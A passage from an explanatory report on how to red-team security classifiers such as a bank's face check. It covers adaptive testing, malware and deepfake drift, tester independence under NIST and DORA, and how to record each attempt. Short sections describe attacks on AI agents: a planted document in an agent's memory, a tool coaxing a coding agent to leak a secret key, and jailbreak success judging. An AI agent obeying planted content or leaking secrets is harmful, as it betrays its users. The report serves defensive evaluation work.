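Attackers can also spread their work over time, which a test made up of separate attempts will miss. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers on agent security and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions. In one such attack, an agent stores a planted document in its memory and acts on it weeks later. Chu was the only person who classified the papers, and the survey left out conventional classifiers, so the finding does not carry over to them directly. But a mail filter that learns from its users' reports also has a kind of memory, and testing it on single messages would not show whether a spammer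 could mislead it over a month.

### Are adaptive tests worth their cost?

Adaptive tests take a lot of work because people have to design them. AutoAttack, the leading automated attack suite in 2020, covered four of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied. It only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely, and it could not be applied directly to many of the others, including detectors. Carlini and colleagues mention a team that spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. A supplier who hands over a working model spares the testers most of the rebuilding.

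Adaptive results are also hard to repeat or compare. If testers get past one supplier's face check in 40% of attempts and another's in 20%, the second check may be better, or the testers may have found a better attack on the first. A fixed set of attacks removes this doubt because testers try the same masks on both checks. It also suits regression testing, in which developers rerun old tests after a change to check whether anything has broken. Tramèr and colleagues accept old attacks only as a "useful sanity check". Even for that purpose, a fixed set becomes less useful as suppliers learn to pass it, so the bank should keep some of its masks secret from the supplier.

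An attacker can adapt without being sophisticated. The attacks that Tramèr and colleagues built were consistently simpler than those the defenses' designers had tried. A fraudster with a phone and a €500 mask can adapt too, as long as he can see in the app whether each attempt worked. Critics say that adaptive tests assume attackers who hardly exist. Carlini and colleagues do ask evaluators to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will spend whatever time the best attack requires, while the phishers whom Apruzzese and colleagues studied cropped and blurred images. But the bank can hold its adaptive testers to the fraudster's budget, and Carlini and colleagues say that a test of a spam detector against outsiders should look very different from a worst-case test.

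The critics have a good argument for using a fixed set of attacks instead of adaptive tests to rank suppliers or check every minor update, but it doesn't extend to testing a claim of robustness. If the bank wants to say that its check resists fraudsters who keep trying, testers have to make repeated attempts to get past it, adapting their attacks as they go. Any attack that works can then be added to the fixed set for the next version.

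### What happens as attacks change over time

A result can also go out of date without anyone targeting the classifier, because the inputs it receives can change after training. This change is called drift. Some of the clearest measurements of drift come from malware, which changes quickly and for which researchers have dated samples.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, studied 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision, the hostile share of what the system blocks:

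F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

A perfect detector scores 1. The mail filter described earlier, with a detection rate of 99% and a precision of 9%, would score 0.17.

They first tested two well-known detectors by cross-validation, a common method that mixes samples from all years, splits them into ten parts, and tests on each part after training on the other nine. Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the researchers instead trained both on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. Malware comes in families of similar programs, and mixing the years almost guarantees that the detector has trained on a relative of each test program, an advantage it lacks when it meets new families in use.

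Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test.

- Every training sample must be older than every test sample.
- Harmless and malicious test samples must come from the same period. Otherwise the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones.
- The share of malware in the test must match the share in real use.

Breaking the third condition can greatly change a result. One version of MaMaDroid scored 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.96 when 90% were, even though the training data was the same and the test apps were still in their proper order.

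Such mistakes are common, and Pendlebury and colleagues admit making them in their earlier work. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* draws its evidence for ten pitfalls from 30 papers at leading security conferences, according to *Is there a Trojan!* (2023), a review of intrusion detectors for connected devices. A high score, even in a respectable publication, is therefore weak evidence until the reader knows how the researchers divided their data.

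Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, followed Drebin for longer, with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They again trained it on 2014 and then scored it in each of the next 48 months. To summarise *N* monthly scores, *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, they used the area under the curve over time (AUT):

AUT = [(*f*₁ + *f*₂)/2 + (*f*₂ + *f*₃)/2 + … + (*f*ₙ₋₁ + *f*ₙ)/2] / (*N* − 1)

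Drebin scored 0.85 in cross-validation, but its AUT was 0.50. A deep-learning detector using the same features had an AUT of 0.49, although the 2018 study had found deep learning the most durable approach over two years.

A single average can hide when a detector fails. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give an AUT of 0.6, and so do three scores of 0.6. Kan and colleagues examined Drebin three months at a time. Its score stayed at about 0.75 for nine months, fell to 0.50 by the fifteenth month, then recovered to 0.55 before ending at 0.14.

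Other kinds of file changed more slowly. A detector for Windows malware had an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and one for malicious PDF files had an AUT of 0.97, though over only ten weeks. None of these figures measure adaptive attacks. Malware authors may have changed their programs for reasons unrelated to Drebin, and a detector's performance may hold steady for a year only because no one tried to evade it.

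Retraining helps. When Kan and colleagues retrained Drebin every month on all the new apps, its AUT rose from 0.50 to 0.79, but someone had to label 201,490 apps. Labelling only the 1% of apps that the detector was least certain about raised AUT to 0.63, achieving nearly half of the gain with 1,993 labels. However, every round of retraining produces a new model that no red team has tested.

Deepfake detectors have a similar problem. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly fake. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The open-source detectors they tested had done extremely well on earlier benchmarks, but on this material their AUC fell by 50%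 for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, and none scored above 0.58.

Newer forgery methods probably explain only part of that fall. People often submitted items they couldn't judge themselves, so the collection is harder than typical uploads. The best of 22 commercial models were more accurate than the open-source ones but less accurate than human forensic analysts. For audio, this comparison is less reliable because the researchers relied partly on commercial detectors to label doubtful recordings. Training the open-source models on part of the collection improved their results on the rest, but the whole collection dates from 2024, so the improvement doesn't show how well they would detect later deepfakes.

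More recent work gives little reason to think the gap has closed. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which presents its own detector, cites a benchmark from the identity-verification company Sumsub in which simple changes to quality defeated most open-source detectors. A fraudster can adapt in this way without any knowledge of the model.

### When a result lapses

A red-team result applies to the classifier version and threshold tested, and to the attacks that existed at the time. If any of these changes, the result no longer applies, although some of the evidence may still be valid.

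The result no longer applies once the model is updated, even if the supplier describes the update as a security improvement. In the table of defences above, random masking combined with adversarial training kept 32% accuracy under attack, while adversarial training alone achieves over 40% on the same kind of model, so the additional defence made the model less robust. When version 4.3 of the face check arrives, the bank can repeat its 1,500 fixed attempts to look for old weaknesses, but the adaptive testers have to start again because their explanations were about version 4.2.

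The effect of a new threshold depends on whether it is lower or higher than the old one. If the invented bank lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 because customers complain, a mask that scored 0.78 and failed in the exercise would now pass. If it raises the threshold to 0.85, every fixed attempt that failed would still fail, so the old success rate becomes an upper limit for those attempts. The old false positive rate no longer applies, since more genuine customers will fail too. If the supplier kept the scores, the bank can recount the fixed attempts at either threshold without new testing. It can't do the same for the adaptive exercise, because different pass or fail results would have led the testers to try different attacks.

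A new attack tool affects only the results for the attack types it improves. Better deepfake software would undermine the bank's result for deepfake videos on a screen, but not its result for paper masks. The bank could retest the deepfake videos and keep the other results.

The bank won't hear about every new tool, so it should also set an expiry date. None of these studies suggests one for face checks, and the malware figures show how easily a fixed interval can go wrong. Someone who tested Drebin after nine months would have seen almost no decline, but six months later it had lost about a third of its score. The invented bank chooses six months and admits that this is a guess. Each month until then, its testers make a few attempts with newly available masks and software, and the bank brings the full retest forward if one gets through. Rerunning the old set wouldn't improve the guess, because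 an unchanged check will most likely go on blocking the same masks.

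## Who should carry out the tests?

A supplier should continually attack its own security classifier, but when other people will rely on the result, someone with less at stake should do the testing. The supplier of the hypothetical bank's face check can use its own engineers' attacks to decide whether version 4.3 is ready to ship. But the bank's auditors, and another bank considering the product, need more independent evidence.

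### Six questions about independence

"Independent testing" in a vendor's announcement may mean only that the testers work for another company. To judge how independent they were, a reader needs to know who chose them, who paid them, who set the scope, who judged success, who controlled publication, and how the testers were connected to the people who built the system. The table gives the usual answers for six arrangements, though a contract can change most of these answers. An accredited laboratory is one whose competence a recognised body has checked, and a bounty is an open offer to pay anyone who finds a way past the classifier.

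| Who tests | Tie to the builders | Who chooses the testers | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who judges success | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development team | They are the builders | Vendor | Vendor | The team | The team | Vendor |
| Internal team outside development | Colleagues | Vendor | Vendor | The team and its managers | The team | Vendor |
| Contractor hired by the vendor | Commercial | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Contractor | Vendor |
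| Accredited laboratory | Commercial | Vendor, from those accredited | Usually the vendor | A set procedure | Laboratory | Usually the vendor |
| Tester hired by the buyer or regulator | None, ideally | Buyer or regulator | Buyer or regulator | Buyer or regulator, within the access the vendor allows | Tester | Buyer or regulator, within the vendor's licence terms |
| Open bounty | None, usually | Nobody, since people volunteer | Vendor, for successes only | Vendor | Vendor | Usually the vendor |

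An honest contractor can still produce a misleading result. Suppose the supplier hires a respected firm to test only printed photographs and replayed videos. The firm makes 150 attempts with each and accurately reports that none succeeded. A flexible mask would have worked, but the supplier didn't ask the firm to test one.

Control of publication can do as much damage. Suppose the supplier hires *k* contractors separately, and each has a probability *m* of missing a serious weakness. Then

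probability that at least one report is clean = 1 − (1 − *m*)ᵏ

If three contractors work independently and each has a 50% chance of missing a weakness, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will miss it. If the supplier can choose which report to publish, buyers will probably see one that doesn't mention the weakness, despite the contractors' independence.

A bounty attracts people the vendor would never have thought to hire. But the vendor decides which submissions earn money, and people who fail have no reason to report their attempts. A bounty can therefore reveal a weakness without showing how often attacks succeed.

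### What insiders and outsiders each bring

The supplier's own staff already have most of what a tester needs. They can read the source code, see the score behind each rejection and switch off individual components. They can start on the day a new version is ready, without negotiating a contract or sending an unreleased model outside the company. If they find a weakness, few people know about it before the engineers fix it.

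An internal team would already have most of what outside evaluators need from a developer. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests advanced AI models, including the safeguards meant to stop people misusing them. After its first year of testing, it listed what outside evaluators need in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The list includes a version of the model without the usual training to avoid harm, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, access for training the model further, regular technical discussions with the company's own evaluators, and the results of the company's internal tests.

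The main argument against insiders is that they gain from a good result. An internal tester who finds a serious weakness a week before launch delays a colleague's product. Even honest testers can be biased, because many decisions in a test are matters of judgement. Suppose 6 of the 150 attempts with flexible masks clearly succeed, and in another 9 the testers can't agree whether the check accepted the mask or the face of the tester wearing it. The success rate is 4% if the doubtful cases count as failures and 10% if they count as successes.

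Outsiders may also think of attacks that the designers missed. Tramèr and colleagues found such attacks on all thirteen defences they studied. But they were among the most experienced attackers in the field, so we can't tell from the study how much of their success came from independence and how much from skill. A bank that hires an independent but mediocre team can't count on similar results.

AISI argues that independent evaluators have more legitimacy, partly because they can choose which risks to test, and that they give a fuller picture of a system than its developer might get alone. AISI is arguing for the value of its own work and offers no comparison of internal and external results. Still, its point about choosing risks is sound, because an evaluator with that freedom would have exposed the missing mask in the contractor example.

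### Combining access with independence

Vendors do not have to choose strictly between insiders and outsiders, because they can give outsiders an insider's access. Tramèr and colleagues had the full code of the defences they attacked and no stake in whether those defences succeeded. AISI's requests would put its evaluators in much the same position, and its account also shows the drawbacks of combining access with independence.

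Giving an outside team deep access creates a security risk, because the team then holds the vendor's commercial secrets and a growing list of ways to defeat its product. AISI restricts information to named people, uses code names for the companies and for each exercise, and has its own systems regularly tested for weaknesses. A small contractor may find it hard to match these precautions.

Testing also takes time. According to AISI, automated tests take a few days to run and one to two weeks with checking and reporting, while full expert red-teaming can take several weeks. To save time, AISI designs its tests and drafts a report template before it receives the model. This also makes it harder for anyone to redefine success after seeing the results. AISI is considering doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but says nobody has settled how similar the two must be. This would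 be risky for a security classifier, because a small update can change which attacks work.

Outside testers also need to keep some information from the vendor. AISI wants guarantees that companies won't log its tests, to protect the tests' integrity. The invented bank has the same problem, because the supplier's servers may receive every video the bank's testers submit. If the supplier trains the next version on those videos, the bank's test objects lose their value for retesting. The bank should get a written promise that the supplier will neither keep the submissions nor train on them.

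Finally, an evaluator that depends on a vendor's goodwill for future access has a reason to soften its criticism. AISI describes itself as a constructive partner to developers, which probably helps it get access but doesn't remove this incentive. Buyers can reduce the incentive by making access a condition of purchase, and regulators can do so by making it a legal requirement.

AISI does not certify systems, even when it has good access to them, because it considers the science too young for an independent evaluation to give confident assurance that a system is safe. A vendor who presents such an evaluation as a certificate would repeat what Honeywell did with the Multics study.

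### What NIST means by an independent tester

Control CA-8 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, covers penetration testing. As reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, it calls for testers with demonstrable skills and experience, including expertise in network, operating system or application security. It also describes a test as measuring resistance only within limits of time, resources and skill. Testers with this expertise are suited to attacking the bank's servers, but they may have no experience of making convincing masks.

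Enhancement CA-8(1), an addition that strengthens the basic control, calls for an independent penetration testing agent or team. According to the copy in STIG Viewer's *Independent Penetration Testing Agent or Team*, such testers must be free from actual or perceived conflicts of interest concerning the development, operation or management of the target system. Being fair-minded is therefore not enough, because other people have reason to doubt the result if the tester helped to build the face check.

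This definition clearly addresses ties to the builders and operators but doesn't mention payment or publication. A contractor who earns most of its income from one vendor might still meet it, although a strict reader could call that a perceived conflict. NIST also doesn't require the same degree of independence in every case. Open Security Architecture, which also republishes the control, includes NIST's advice that a risk assessment should guide how independent the testers need to be.

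Red-team exercises have a separate enhancement, CA-8(2). As quoted in SPARTA's *CA-8(2)*, it requires the organisation to simulate adversaries' attempts to compromise its systems under applicable rules of engagement. The organisation defines the exercises, and the requirement itself doesn't call for outsiders. An organisation that reports meeting CA-8(2) may therefore have used its own staff.

### The EU's rules for testing banks

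The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs the computer systems of banks and other financial firms, has much more detailed rules. For ordinary tests, all but the smallest firms must use independent testers, internal or external. A firm that uses internal testers must give them enough resources and avoid conflicts of interest when designing and running the test. The invented bank could use its own staff to attack the face check, as long as they had no stake in the check's success.

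DORA is stricter about threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers against a firm's live systems. Firms selected by authorities must normally run these tests at least every three years. A firm that uses internal testers must hire external ones every three tests. FMA's *DORA*, a guide from the Austrian financial regulator, interprets this as every third test, so a firm that tests every three years would need external testers only once in nine years. Banks that the EU classifies as significant must always use external testers.

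A firm needs the authority's approval to use internal testers, and the authority must check that the firm has enough resources and has avoided conflicts of interest. Even then, an outside provider must supply the threat intelligence, which is research into who might attack the firm and how. This matters because insiders tend to share assumptions about which attacks are likely.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the qualifications.

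- An external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red-teaming, and two more testers with at least two years each. The testers must provide at least five references from earlier work.
- An internal team needs a leader and at least two other members. All of them must have worked for the firm, or for a technology provider in the same group, for the past 12 months.
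- A team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal, so a firm can't satisfy the rule on outsiders by adding one consultant to its own staff.

For a face check, these qualifications could exclude the best tester, such as someone who has made flexible masks for ten years but has no red-teaming references. In exceptional circumstances, firms may hire external testers who don't meet every criterion if they take suitable measures against the added risk and record those measures.

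Under these rules, the firm still hires and pays its testers, but it can't sign the contract if the authority thinks the testers don't qualify. The firm writes the scope, and the authority approves it. The outside intelligence provider proposes attack scenarios, and the firm chooses at least three. This is a sensible compromise, because the firm knows which of its systems matter, and the authority can object if the firm leaves out systems it would rather not have tested.

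The drawback is that the exercise takes months. Gathering intelligence typically takes about four weeks, the attack phase lasts at least twelve, and the testers then have up to four weeks to write their report. The authority receives a summary and confirms that the test followed the rules, but it does not confirm that the firm is secure. Testers may not disclose the results without authorisation, so the bank's customers do not see the report.

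A threat-led test wouldn't replace the hypothetical bank's 1,500 attempts either, because the testers pursue agreed objectives by whatever route works and may never try a mask. But DORA could help the bank with its supplier, which refused access to the model. Contracts for services that support critical or important functions must oblige the supplier to cooperate in threat-led tests and must give the firm rights of access, inspection and audit. Lawyers would need to advise whether those rights cover a face-matching model's internals, and the bank would do better to settle this before signing the contract.

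DORA also lets a supplier hire an external tester for a pooled test covering several financial firms if a test might harm the supplier's other customers or the confidentiality of their data. One of the financial firms directs the work. Ten banks that use the same face check could therefore share one thorough test, and the supplier would sign the contract with the tester but not control the test.

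### CrowdStrike and NSS Labs

The dispute between CrowdStrike and NSS Labs shows what can happen when a vendor and a tester disagree over publication. In April 2016, CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs, a testing company, to privately test its security software, Falcon. CrowdStrike considered the results inaccurate. According to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019), the tests identified legitimate applications such as Skype as malicious. NSS Labs tested again, and while the companies were discussing a third round, it told CrowdStrike that it was also planning a public test.

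NSS Labs obtained CrowdStrike's Falcon through another company and planned to present its test results at a major industry conference starting on 14 February 2017. CrowdStrike sued on 10 February and asked a federal court to stop the presentation.

In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*, the US District Court for the District of Delaware refused to stop NSS Labs from publishing a report of its test results. A private contract barred NSS Labs from using CrowdStrike's confidential information in a public test, but the judge wasn't convinced that it had done so. The judge reasoned that if the results were wrong, CrowdStrike could rebut them publicly, and readers would learn how far to trust NSS Labs in future. Blocking the report would do more harm than publishing it, because security products change so fast that the results might be worthless by the time the case ended. The judge also agreed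 that NSS Labs' business would be at risk if vendors could block a report whenever they questioned its methods.

CrowdStrike's Falcon came 12th out of 13 products in NSS Labs' public test, according to the Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*. NSS Labs charged $2,500 for the full comparison. Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Fails In Bid To Stop NSS Labs From Publishing Test Results* reports that CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, argued that the tester's business model undermined its claim to be independent. NSS Labs hadn't charged CrowdStrike for the public test, but the objection has some merit. NSS Labs sold reports to buyers, which rewards a tester for striking results, and private tests to vendors, which rewards it for keeping them happy.

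In May 2019, the companies reached a confidential settlement. NSS Labs retracted the Falcon results and apologised, saying that its testing had been incomplete and that it hadn't properly configured Falcon with its prevention features switched on. Outsiders can't tell how far NSS Labs had changed its mind and how far it was meeting the terms of the settlement. But the stated fault is specific and serious, and if the statement is accurate, CrowdStrike had been right about the test. In 2017, without a full evidentiary record, the judge had described the data as "likely true", and the public correction that the court expected took 27 months.

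NSS Labs had meanwhile sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a non-profit whose members include security vendors. It accused them of conspiring to boycott its tests. SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET* reports that a judge dismissed the claims in August 2019, partly because NSS Labs hadn't shown harm to the market. The judge allowed NSS Labs to amend the complaint, but it dropped the case in December instead, so the boycott allegation never went to trial.

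By then, NSS Labs had removed the names of low-scoring vendors from its 2019 group test, a policy its chief executive described as "promote, not demote". Buyers could still learn which products had done well but not which to avoid. The company closed in October 2020 and blamed the pandemic, though former employees told SearchSecurity that its troubles had begun earlier (*NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil*). There is no good evidence that the lawsuits caused the closure.

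Anup Ghosh, head of a vendor that had done well in the 2017 test, told SecurityWeek that several reputable testers should evaluate each product, because every tester has strengths and weaknesses. A second laboratory that switched on Falcon's prevention features would probably have produced a different result, giving buyers a reason to ask why the two differed.

### How much should the vendor know in advance?

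AMTSO addresses such disputes with rules for how testers and vendors deal with each other. Its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) covers public and private tests and specifies what information the two sides should exchange, and how. AMTSO has since revised the standard, and AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026), a test plan from January, refers to version 1.3 as the current one.

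AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) describes a recent test run under the rules. The laboratory, MRG Effitas, published its test plan and notified vendors on 20 May, six days before testing began. Two vendors became "participants", which gave them certain guaranteed rights in return for attestations, and six others were only "included". Vendors could comment in two phases, the second ending on 1 September. A product can be tested even if its vendor doesn't become a participant, so a vendor can't keep a weak product out by declining to take part.

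NSS Labs objected that telling vendors in advance how they would be tested was like giving them the answers to an exam. DORA lends this some support, since it keeps defenders unaware of threat-led tests because the European Commission expects staff who know about a test to be more alert than usual. A supplier who knew the date of the bank's exercise could likewise tighten the face check for a week.

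However, the Falcon test shows the danger of too little contact, since a vendor can spot a wrong setting that the tester has missed. A tester can reduce this risk by giving the vendor notice of the settings it will use, without handing over the malware samples or masks, which would let the vendor prepare for the test. Compliance with AMTSO's protocol is useful evidence that a vendor had a chance to object, but it doesn't show that the attacks were difficult.

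The hypothetical bank tells the supplier that testing will take place within the next three months. The supplier confirms the settings of version 4.2 in writing, but is not told the dates or what the masks look like. After the tests, the supplier has ten working days to comment on the draft report but cannot veto it. The bank corrects any errors of fact and prints the supplier's comments.

### Researchers whom nobody hired

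Some outsiders test a product without the vendor's invitation, which avoids most conflicts of interest but exposes them to legal trouble. CrowdStrike's standard terms barred customers from giving third parties access to Falcon and prohibited competitive analysis. NSS Labs replied that it had never had to click through those terms and didn't know what the company that gave it access had agreed to. The judge accepted this for the purposes of the urgent hearing. A researcher who had personally accepted the terms would have been in a weaker position.

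The judge also cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 as a sign of the public interest in assessments of product performance. This US law voids clauses in form contracts that restrict a party from making such assessments. He didn't decide whether it overrode CrowdStrike's terms, so researchers can't rely much on the ruling.

Authentication systems are even harder for uninvited researchers to test. Someone can install a malware scanner on their own computer and attack it there, but a bank's face check runs on a live service. A researcher who tries to open an account using another person's face looks like a fraudster to the bank. The bank can solve this by publishing rules that specify which tests it permits and whose identities researchers may use, and that promise no legal action against anyone who follows them. Without such rules, the most independent researchers have the strongest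 reason not to test the system.

### What the report should disclose about the testers

Readers can judge independence only if the report answers the six questions and describes what each side knew in advance. The hypothetical bank hires an outside firm and discloses the following.

| Question | The invented bank's disclosure |
|---|---|
| Ties to the builders | Three testers from an outside firm, none of whom has worked for the supplier or on the face check |
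| Choice of testers | The bank chose the firm from three bids, and the supplier nominated none of them |
| Payment | The bank pays a fixed fee that does not depend on the result, and the firm also does other work for the bank |
| Scope | The bank set it, and the supplier's refusal of access to the model ruled out some attacks |
| Judgement of success | A second tester from the same firm confirms each success, and the report lists doubtful cases separately |
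| Publication | The firm may publish a summary if the bank describes the result misleadingly, and the supplier may comment but not veto |
| Notice and access | The supplier knew the three-month period but not the dates, and agreed not to keep or train on the submissions |
| Other tests | The bank lists every exercise it has commissioned on version 4.2, including any it abandoned |

The last row guards against an organisation commissioning several reports and showing only the best. It covers only the bank's own exercises, so a careful reader would also ask the supplier for a similar list.

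The bank also has an interest in the result, because it wants to give its auditors good news. It chose the firm, pays it and may hire it again, and it decided to leave out injection attacks. The auditors could ask to approve the scope before testing begins, as the authorities approve it under DORA. If the auditors first see the scope in the finished report, they can object to an exclusion, but finding out whether it mattered would mean paying for another exercise.

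## How should each attempt be recorded?

Testers should open a numbered record before each attempt and complete it whether or not the attack works. A list of successes is much less useful because it doesn't show how often attacks succeed. Suppose the invented bank's testers hand over six recordings in which a flexible mask got past the face check. The bank can't tell from the recordings whether the masks succeeded in 4% of 150 attempts or 1% of 600.

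Recording failed attempts also shows how much effort a success took. NIST describes a public competition to hijack AI agents, in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts on 13 models. With a record of only the successful attacks, a reader couldn't tell whether a model was hijacked after ten attempts or ten thousand.

Testers should log failures mainly to prevent selective reporting. A tester who wants a dramatic result can practise with twenty masks and log only the best one, and a vendor's own tester can dismiss a successful attack as a faulty set-up. Both are harder to do if testers record each attempt before they know its result. The bank should also compare the testers' records with the face check's own event log, which ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems, also covers. If the log shows 1,530 submissions and the testers produce 1,500 records, they should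 account for the other 30 submissions.

### What goes into a record

The right-hand column describes one attempt by the bank's testers. Every entry in it is invented.

| Field | Reason for recording it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt number | A gap in the sequence reveals a missing record | 1,087 |
| Time | The bank can match the record to the event log | 14:20 on the 22nd day of testing |
| Tester | Success may depend on one person's skill | Tester B |
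| Version and threshold | The result applies only to these | Version 4.2, threshold 0.80 |
| Attack type | The bank reports a separate rate for each | (8) flexible mask |
| Starting sample | Readers can see how many different objects the testers used | Mask 4 of 15, made from photographs of volunteer 4, on its seventh use |
| Change made | Authorised people can repeat the attack, but someone who steals the log can't | None since the first use. Construction notes are in restricted storage under FM-04 |
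| Queries used | They measure effort and use up the query budget | 1 for this attempt, 1,087 of 1,500 in total |
| Score and decision | A near miss differs from a clear rejection | Accepted. The bank added the score, 0.83, after testing ended |
| Hostile function | The system may have accepted the input for some other reason | Tester C watched the recording and confirmed that the mask covered tester B's face throughout. Tester A, judging separately, agreed |
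| Other alarms | Another layer might have stopped the attack | Fraud monitoring flagged the phone for repeated applications |
| Repeat result | A reliable attack is worse than a lucky one | The app accepted this mask in 2 of its 10 uses |
| Outcome | The bank counts these | Verified success |

The testers saw only "accepted", as the scope statement required. The attempt still counts as a success despite the fraud-monitoring alarm, because the bank put monitoring outside the system boundary. But the bank can learn from the alarm that a fraudster might have had trouble using the account.

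Recording the starting sample and the change matters because, as CSET notes, flaws in machine-learning models are often harder to identify precisely than those in other software. The supplier may never learn exactly why its model accepted mask 4. In that case, an example that reproduces the error is the best available description of the flaw.

How testers check the hostile function depends on the classifier. They can run an altered malware sample on an isolated machine to see whether it still does its damage, or check that a reworded phishing message still leads its reader to the false login page. Make-up is harder to check than a full mask, because the tester's own face stays visible and the face check might have accepted it as the volunteer's without make-up. The bank can find out by submitting the tester's bare face as a control, but it would have to add these submissions to its budget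 and leave them out of the attack success rate.

### Progress is not success

An attack can make progress without reaching its goal. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automated red-teaming tools, separates such progress from verified success. In one case, a tool tried to make a coding agent reveal a secret key. The agent ran a harmless diagnostic test, and the tool used the result to make its next request more convincing. This was progress, but none of the agent's ten replies contained the key, so the attack failed.

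Zhou and colleagues check whether the protected information reached someone who shouldn't have it, rather than relying on the attacking tool's report of success or an agent's claim to have leaked something. They record failed runs separately, because a timeout is not evidence that the agent resisted.

The invented bank needs the same distinction. If a mask passes the liveness check but fails the face match, that progress is worth recording because a better likeness might get through. If the app crashes during an attempt, the attempt is void. If 50 of the 150 mask attempts were void and six succeeded, the success rate would be 6% of the 100 valid attempts. Counting the crashes as rejections would lower the rate to 4%, so the crashes would make the face check look better.

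### How much the judge can change the result

Someone has to decide what to write in the outcome field, and research on language models shows how much can depend on that decision. After a red team asks a model for something harmful, a person or program judges whether the reply is harmful enough to count as a successful attack. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on such tests, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judging program.

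Wan and colleagues then compared different evaluators on the same replies. They used an automated attack to put 520 harmful requests to each of two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, and ran eight evaluators from the reviewed papers on the 1,040 replies. One evaluator searched for refusal phrases such as "I cannot", three were classifiers, and four prompted another language model for a verdict. One of the researchers labelled every reply by hand and found 48 successful attacks. The table compares five of the evaluators with those labels.

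| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Hand-labelled successes missed | Extra successes counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| Language model rating harm from 1 to 5, without criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
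| Language model answering yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

Llama 3 could appear to be the more robust model under the HarmBench classifier and the less robust one under OpenAI Moderation, but the hand labels show little difference between the two models. The HarmBench classifier missed 14 successful attacks on Llama 3 that requested misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation classified each reply without the request and flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

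Some of these differences are plain errors, while others come from different ideas of harm. Wan and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for fake news, wrote an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. A search for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack because the model didn't refuse, but a person might reasonably judge it harmless.

The success rate also depends on the cutoff for counting an attempt as a success. With the evaluator that rated harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when every score of 3 or more counted and 1.3% when only a 5 counted, as in some of the reviewed papers.

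Large differences between attacks were more consistent across evaluators. A second attack, which altered the models themselves, succeeded between 66% and 97% of the time, depending on the evaluator and the model, and its success rate was far above the first attack's under all eight evaluators. So the choice of evaluator is most likely to change a conclusion when two results are close.

The hand labels are not ground truth either, since they come from one person. The experiment also used only one set of English requests, and the review left out work on malware detection. A face check gives a much clearer result than a language model, but some attempts are still doubtful, like the nine with flexible masks in the earlier example.

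### How to check the judges

The judges need a written criterion before they see any results. Wan and colleagues wrote theirs after a pilot and fixed it before labelling the replies they reported. They ask researchers to state how much success depends on the model doing what was requested and how much on the harm that could follow. Their own rule for severe requests counted a reply that gave steps as a success, even if the steps wouldn't work. That makes sense for testing whether a model refuses, but such a reply is not a verified success as this report uses the term, because nobody has shown that it kept its hostile function.

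The bank's criterion for flexible masks might require that the app accepts the application, that the mask stays in place throughout the recording, and that none of the tester's own face is visible. Partial masks and make-up need different wording. The criterion should also cover doubtful cases. The bank lists these separately and gives the success rate with and without them.

Two people should then judge each attempt without seeing each other's answers. At the bank, these are the two testers who didn't wear the mask. They should report how often they agreed, but raw agreement is misleading when successes are rare, for the same reason that accuracy is. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

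κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

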